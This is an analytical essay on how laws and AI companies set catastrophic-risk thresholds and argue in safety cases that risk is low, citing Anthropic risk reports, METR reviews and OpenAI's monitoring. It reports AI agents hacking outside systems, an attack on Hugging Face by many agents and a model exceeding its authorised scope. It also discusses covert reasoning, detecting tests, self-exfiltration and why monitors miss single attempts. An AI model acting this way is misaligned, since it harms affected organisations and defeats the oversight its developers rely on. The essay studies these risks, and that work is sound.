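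New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It barred the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

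The EU's AI Act instead defines systemic risk broadly, by a model's reach and its effects on health, safety and society, with no minimum number of deaths. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they define measurable risk tiers and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. In effect, each company writes its own acceptance criteria and European officials review them.

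California's definition of catastrophe sets only a minimum level of harm. Like aviation's top class of failures, it therefore groups an accident that kills 51 people with one that kills everybody, though almost any way of weighing harms would require the second to be much rarer. The definition also requires a "single incident", so if a flaw shared by every copy of a medical model killed 500 patients one at a time in different hospitals, the deaths probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

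### What the companies promise

Companies' own definitions of unacceptable harm vary even more:

| Document | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage in a single incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
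| Meta's framework | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm", with no definition |

The last four rows describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. An accident with 500 deaths would count as a catastrophe under one OpenAI document but not as severe harm under the other. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which may go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently.

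OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to setting a risk threshold. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". If it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it may treat the threshold as crossed. These procedures are sensible, but the rules for accepting risk don't include a figure for what is acceptable, so even an outsider who knew the exact probability of disaster couldn't tell whether OpenAI would release the model.

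This is typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The companies did especially badly on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13, and almost all the others were below 10. No company set a maximum probability for harm of a given severity, and none described a proper process for choosing its tolerance, such as consulting the public. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims of its own.

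The scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice may be better or worse. They also checked whether a commitment existed but did not judge its quality. A company that openly accepted a 10 percent chance of killing a thousand people would therefore do better on this criterion than a careful company that gave no number. SaferAI, which ran the evaluation, had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Despite these limitations, the missing probabilities still make it harder to hold a company to its policy.

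Some capability thresholds are more specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets one for AI self-improvement, which is met if improvements as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at its "Critical" thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. Other thresholds rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift", and no company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as how often an attacker may get past them.

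A company also isn't really bound by a threshold it can drop just after exceeding it. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, then released Grok 4 in July 2025. The model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds, and xAI left them out of the final framework it published the following month. Stelling and colleagues don't show that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

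### Borrowing a number

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he and his students named the Compton constant. He suggested following the example of Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project. Some of the project's scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, so physicists calculated the chance of a runaway reaction before the first test.

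Sources disagree about Compton's limit. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The Guardian's report on Tegmark's proposal gave the limit as one in three million, which is nine times as strict and looks like a garbled version of Buck's figure. It's possible that no one ever calculated a probability. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that probability had nothing to do with it.

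Even a limit of three in a million is about 16,000 times stricter than the 4.9 percent risk that Jones's model allows for γ = 2. Jones weighs extinction against decades of rapid growth, whereas Compton's limit, as Buck reports it, did not count the benefits of going ahead. Yet ordinary cost-benefit analysis could produce a similar limit. At 10 million dollars a life, a three-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 240 billion dollars, so a project worth less than that would not justify the risk.

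A binding limit of this size would be hard to distinguish from a ban. Bethe had a physical theory and a large margin for error, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. The chance that the safety argument is wrong would therefore probably keep a developer from meeting the limit, however safe the model was.

Copying limits from other industries doesn't determine the number either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators accept yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Buhl and colleagues' paper on safety cases gives a sample objective of one in 10 million a year, which falls within that range, but so would an objective 1,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. They add that company revenue, which shipping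 regulators have used to measure benefits, would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Terrorists could attempt a biological attack without AI, so a company may ask how much its model adds to the danger. This added danger is the marginal risk, and the total danger from all sources is the absolute risk. For a new danger, such as an AI that escapes human control, the two are about the same because little or no risk existed before.

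Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the risk AI adds when a danger existed before AI. They warn against expressing these limits as percentages of the existing risk, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. It is also unclear whether the baseline for measuring added risk should include AI models already in use.

If the baseline includes earlier AI models, the total risk can grow without limit. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 0.2 percent without AI, and a rule allows each new model to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk that exists when it comes out. If twenty models in a row each add 0.09 points, they all pass, and the yearly chance reaches 2 percent, ten times where it started. If the rule measured every model against the risk without AI, the second release would break it.

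Competition creates a similar problem even with a single round of releases. Suppose two companies plan to release equally dangerous models, either of which alone would raise the risk by 0.09 points. Each can truthfully argue that its release makes no difference, because the other model will be available anyway. Both go ahead, and the risk rises by 0.09 points, but neither company accepts responsibility for the increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models in this way could lead every company to be reckless because it expects the others to be.

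Several company policies have allowed this kind of reasoning. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released similar capabilities without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Meta promised to stop development only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so a second model with the same ability might not qualify. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

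Companies have a reasonable argument for counting only the risk they add. If a dangerous model is already free to download and nobody can withdraw it, keeping an equivalent one off the market loses its benefits and may save no one. Under expected utility theory, too, a company should compare the consequences of its own options, which means counting only the difference it makes. But a regulator with authority over the whole industry can stop both competing companies, so it should consider the full 0.09 points of risk.

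A fixed baseline partly solves this problem, and OpenAI already uses one. Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as later AI models provide more help. This prevents the gradual drift in the first example, but OpenAI would still need a limit on the total risk from several models that cross the same threshold.

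### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed new limits. Anthropic's limits mainly slow development. According to Business Standard, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer over time.

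Dario Amodei also outlined a law for the whole industry. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, and meet safety thresholds before advancing. The government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe. This blocking power could limit risk or capability, depending on how legislators defined "unsafe", but the waiting period would limit only the pace of development.

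If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12 percent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by at most 50 to 75 percent. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. The value of the wait depends on how people use it. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples, 90 days of work removes about 2.6 percent and 14 days about 0.4 percent. Anthropic's wait at least comes just after the new model exists, when Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest. A waiting period is also easy to define and needs no estimate of risk, but it delays safe and dangerous models equally.

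OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

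To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the n words (or fragments of words) that actually came next the probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n) / n)

A model that gave every correct word a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ. A risk limit based on perplexity would have much the same weakness as a compute threshold. Two models with equal perplexity can have different safeguards and different tendencies to misbehave, and better tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Companies would also have to agree on which text to predict and how to divide it up for their figures to be comparable.

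Neither company proposed a maximum permitted probability of catastrophe. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but never zero. Business Standard points out that neither company clearly defined when a system becomes too capable to deploy, and that there is no agreed way to decide whether a model can safely help train its successor.

Critics objected to the proposals for different reasons. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", which would replace OpenAI's movable capability limit with a permanent one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

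## How do AI developers argue that catastrophe is unlikely enough?

A company whose policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe still has to decide whether each model's risk is acceptable. Anthropic explains its reasoning in unusual detail in its August 2026 Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages and has the main parts of a safety case. The report covers three dangers: AI models that deliberately work against people, AI that automates research and makes progress too fast to manage, and chemical and biological weapons.

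### Splitting up the risk

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's definition of misalignment. A computation inside a model is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model, and if it could influence what the model does. Honest mistakes don't count. If version A of the agent lost a billion dollars by misreading a number, that accident would be outside the calculation.

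Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody prevents. It then splits most of this risk into three parts:

risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it exists. It is pervasive if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

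expected harm = (chance that it occurs) × (average harm if it does) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents)

Anthropic fills in these factors with words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm combined | Included at left | Low |

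thezvi calls the decomposition an accounting identity and doubts that it is useful, since nobody can measure the factors. It does at least make the company commit to a reason why each kind of risk is small. Known misalignment is common but mild, while pervasive misalignment could be terrible but probably doesn't exist. Context-dependent misalignment is the most like a rare severe failure, and Anthropic has the least evidence about it. The company relies mainly on its experience with earlier models, and on its judgement that current models couldn't complete all the steps a catastrophe would require.

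The missing rating for the harm of pervasive misalignment matters because Anthropic's wording is compatible with vastly different expected harms. Suppose "very low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance and a third of the harm gets past the safeguards. If the harm would be 1 trillion dollars, the expected harm is about 33 million dollars. If everyone alive would die, and each death is valued at 10 million dollars, the expected harm is about 2.7 trillion dollars.

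### The claim that models can't hide much

Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could plan or carry out harmful actions that Anthropic's tests and monitoring would miss. If models can't do this, the absence of alarming evidence is good evidence that nothing is badly wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

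The factors in the decomposition can therefore all be wrong together. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe misalignment and the safeguards miss it one time in ten, so the chance of unprevented misalignment is 1 in 10,000. If Claim 1 is false, the chance of severe misalignment is 1 in 20 and the safeguards miss it nine times in ten. A 5 percent chance that Claim 1 is false then raises the overall chance of unprevented misalignment from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 430, which is 23 times as high.

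In the tests supporting Claim 1, models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at keeping secrets in their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and hide them. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally let several models' written reasoning affect their training rewards, which gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that looks good, whatever it is doing. The error affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for one model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes it substantially reduced how much monitors can learn from that model's reasoning.

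Anthropic also argues that a model that wanted to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would be monitored, and that the company would probably catch at least one. If monitors have an independent 30 percent chance of catching each attempt, the company has a 97 percent chance of catching a model that tries ten times, but only a 30 percent chance of catching one that tries once. The argument therefore works well against frequent misbehaviour but poorly against a single disastrous act. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic makes a separate claim about irreversible harms. It thinks the most likely ones are a model copying itself out of the company or running inside it without permission, and that staff would probably stop either in time. thezvi is unconvinced, especially about later models.

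Events in 2026 give some reason for doubt. In July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident. Because these incidents happened during evaluations rather than ordinary work inside the company, they don't directly test Anthropic's claim about catching repeated attempts. They do show that a serious incident can go unnoticed in the company's records until somebody has a reason to look.

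The incidents were also rare. thezvi reports 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended internet access, with three incidents of hacking, or about one in 47,000. A test of 1,000 such occasions would have had about a 2 percent chance of including a hacking incident.

### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated this kind of risk as very low but not fully negligible. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

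In a later document, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. It did not claim to have found a new route to catastrophe, and it thought its arguments probably still supported an assessment of "very low". This response is sensible because an unexpected failure lowers confidence in the whole argument, including parts unrelated to cybersecurity.

"Very low" would also have been wrong for a simpler reason, which thezvi points out. Anthropic rates the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model as low, and the overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Thezvi would call the overall risk medium. As far as he can tell, Anthropic doesn't strictly define these words, so evidence can't settle the disagreement.

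The company gives more numbers for biological weapons. For a state or other well-resourced group that might develop a weapon much worse than Covid-19, it estimates:

- a 1 to 10 percent chance that the group makes a serious attempt
- a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would give Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

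Multiplying averages in this way can understate the risk, because groups that expect to succeed are more likely to try. Suppose half of the groups have a 19 percent chance of trying and a 19 percent chance of succeeding if they try, and the other half have a 1 percent chance of each. Both averages are 10 percent, which multiply to 1 percent, but the average chance of a successful attempt is 1.8 percent.

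Even as it stands, the range is hard to call low in absolute terms. One in 50 per decade is about 0.2 percent a year, or 20,000 times the sample objective of one in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues suggest for an event with 1,000 deaths. Anthropic says a 1 percent yearly chance of another Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times the harm of Covid-19. If its models were responsible for 1 percent of a 0.2 percent yearly chance of such harm, the expected damage would still be billions of dollars a year. Anthropic rates the biological risk as low but not negligible.

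Anthropic also had to correct its February biological risk rating, which it changed from "very low" to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were not running on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Nobody seems to have used the gap to work on a weapon, but the February argument had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing. Readers could not have discovered this from the argument's logic or wording.

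### What outside reviewers found

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's earlier arguments with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it found Anthropic's argument less convincing. METR thought Anthropic had not done enough to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, and had provided little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

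METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers. Claim 1, on which the August argument most depends, is a later version of that claim, so the same doubt applies to it. METR also objected that Anthropic never said how often a model would have to misbehave before Anthropic concluded that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a figure, Anthropic can dismiss any single incident as an exception.

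METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record provides little evidence about very rare failures, and a company can't have such a record when it is deciding whether to release a model.

The second review was harsher. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The model had already scored near the top on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

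The lowest answer employees could give was that the model had less than a 50 percent chance of being able to replace such a researcher within three months. All 16 would have chosen that answer even if each had privately put the chance at 40 percent. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up with them, four said the model fell short of the threshold. METR found no sign of strong pressure but thought such follow-ups could bias the results. It also noted that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers completely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

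METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field. A decision-maker who has only the company's document can't tell whether an inadequate argument has reached the right conclusion.

These reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. During the pilot, the company could veto publication of METR's work on automated research, though the work was published without redactions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

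### Where the benefits appear

The August report lists benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, including delaying the wide release of Mythos Preview, supporting safety laws such as California's SB 53, studying alignment and publishing information about risks. Anthropic concludes that the benefits of its continued AI development outweigh the downsides. thezvi sees some merit in the list but says the company obviously can't be objective about itself.

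These benefits come mostly from Anthropic's influence on the industry, not from the work its models do for customers. The test also applies to the company as a whole, so Anthropic could pass it with either version A or version B of the agent. The test therefore wouldn't help Anthropic decide whether $10 million a year justified ten times the rate of severe failure.

The report treats average performance as evidence of danger. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, and a newer internal model, identified only as Model 2, scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. A higher average score therefore brings a model closer to needing stronger safeguards, but the report gives no measure of how much extra risk the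 improvement is worth.

### OpenAI's review at each stage

OpenAI added safety cases to its process in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

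The evidence has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. During training, OpenAI can't yet count on a model to behave well, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment, and checks whether monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Once employees and customers have access, the model's alignment matters more. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this slows releases.

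These safeguards may become less independent of one another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The defending models may have the same blind spots as the attacking ones.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to the November account, the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations. Advisers who think the risk is too high can object, but they don't have a veto under these rules. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August, so this may change.

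Outsiders have started to examine some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

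### The response to the Hugging Face attack

METR later estimated that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The damage was apparently far below what either company's policies would count as a catastrophe, but the attack was alarming because so many copies of a model failed together.

OpenAI suspended many research tasks in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It paused training for two weeks on the models it was about to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI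 said it was responding both to the attack and to the possibility, as it saw it, that its next model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

OpenAI therefore weighed known costs against a risk for which it published no figure. The chance of failure needed to justify those costs depends on how much damage the failure would do. For example, if extra monitoring costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a severe failure, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a $1 billion failure is above 20 percent, or when the yearly chance of a $100 billion failure is above 0.2 percent. The decision looks worth its cost if the attack was a warning of something a hundred times worse, but not if it was the worst that could happen.

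Under one of the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity when monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A pause that costs $100,000 is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. Staff don't need to estimate the probability precisely, since it will be well above that level for most unexplained alarms.

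OpenAI then replayed its records of the attack with the new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers who built the monitoring already knew what had happened.

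A real incident on 20 September was a better test of the monitoring. A model in training gained access to the live internet, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. Although the monitoring had worked, OpenAI presumably stopped because an earlier safeguard had failed.

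### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company was shelving the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

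By delaying, OpenAI gave up some average benefit because of a dangerous kind of failure. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers lost only the improvement from one version to the next. If the delay cost $100 million and a severe failure would cost $10 billion, the delay had to lower the chance of a severe failure by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Without an older model to sell, the company would have lost far more by waiting and might have decided differently on the same evidence.

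The decision also shows how much the result depends on what "reliably" means. A model that exceeded its authority in one test in ten would clearly fail, but one that did so once in 100,000 tests might pass, even though it would do so 100 times a year at version A's volume of 10 million tasks. Unless OpenAI publishes the rate it observed and the rate it would accept, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a strict standard or a lenient one.

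A model can still pose risks if its developer doesn't release it. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its employees use it, and most of the routes to catastrophe described in the August report begin inside an AI company. For example, a model that helps with safety research could sabotage that research.

### Is the list of dangers complete?

Anthropic's argument about misalignment covers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models and influencing decisions in major governments. Anthropic claims that any remaining routes add little risk. METR accepted a similar claim about the same eight routes in its review of Opus 4.6. thezvi rejects the claim because the company chose the list and then explained why it could handle each item. A better test would be whether the list covered dangers that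 the company had not been thinking about. In his view, much of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do, and Anthropic's focus on deliberate damage excludes that kind of harm.

Writing as safety engineers, Feakins and colleagues make the related criticism that safety cases for frontier AI lack established hazard analysis. Engineers in older industries examine a system and its surroundings piece by piece, rather than starting with a few frightening scenarios. They ask how each piece might fail and what would follow, whether or not anyone intended harm.

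Hazard analysis can't be done on a language model itself, because its billions of learned numbers don't divide into parts with known functions, but it can be done on parts of the system around the model. Several of the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August were ordinary engineering mistakes, such as filters that weren't running and an unmonitored agent with access to sensitive computers. An engineer would have had a good chance of finding them by asking what would happen if each safeguard were switched off, and who would notice. The model's own behaviour would still be uncertain, but claims that the safeguards would catch bad behaviour would be more credible.

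### Will companies ever make a high-assurance case?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that companies will make high-assurance safety cases, which would have to establish with great confidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely. He is particularly doubtful if powerful AI arrives soon. Neither company has published such a case. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in August and, according to Axios, did not broadly slow development in response.

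The best evidence against Greenblatt's view is that companies have made real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI paused training twice and gave up a release, and Anthropic later delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks. An argument can also be useful without providing high assurance. Because Anthropic had written down its claims about Opus 4.6, METR could identify the weak ones. Publishing a risk rating in February also allowed Anthropic to correct it later.

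But these replies show that companies will take precautions, which is compatible with Greenblatt's doubt. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and each ended when the company judged its own safeguards to be good enough. Gathering the evidence for a high-assurance case could take far longer, if it is possible at all for models that may recognise when someone is testing them. A company that waited for that evidence would fall behind competitors that didn't, so the doubt seems justified unless a regulator makes them all wait.
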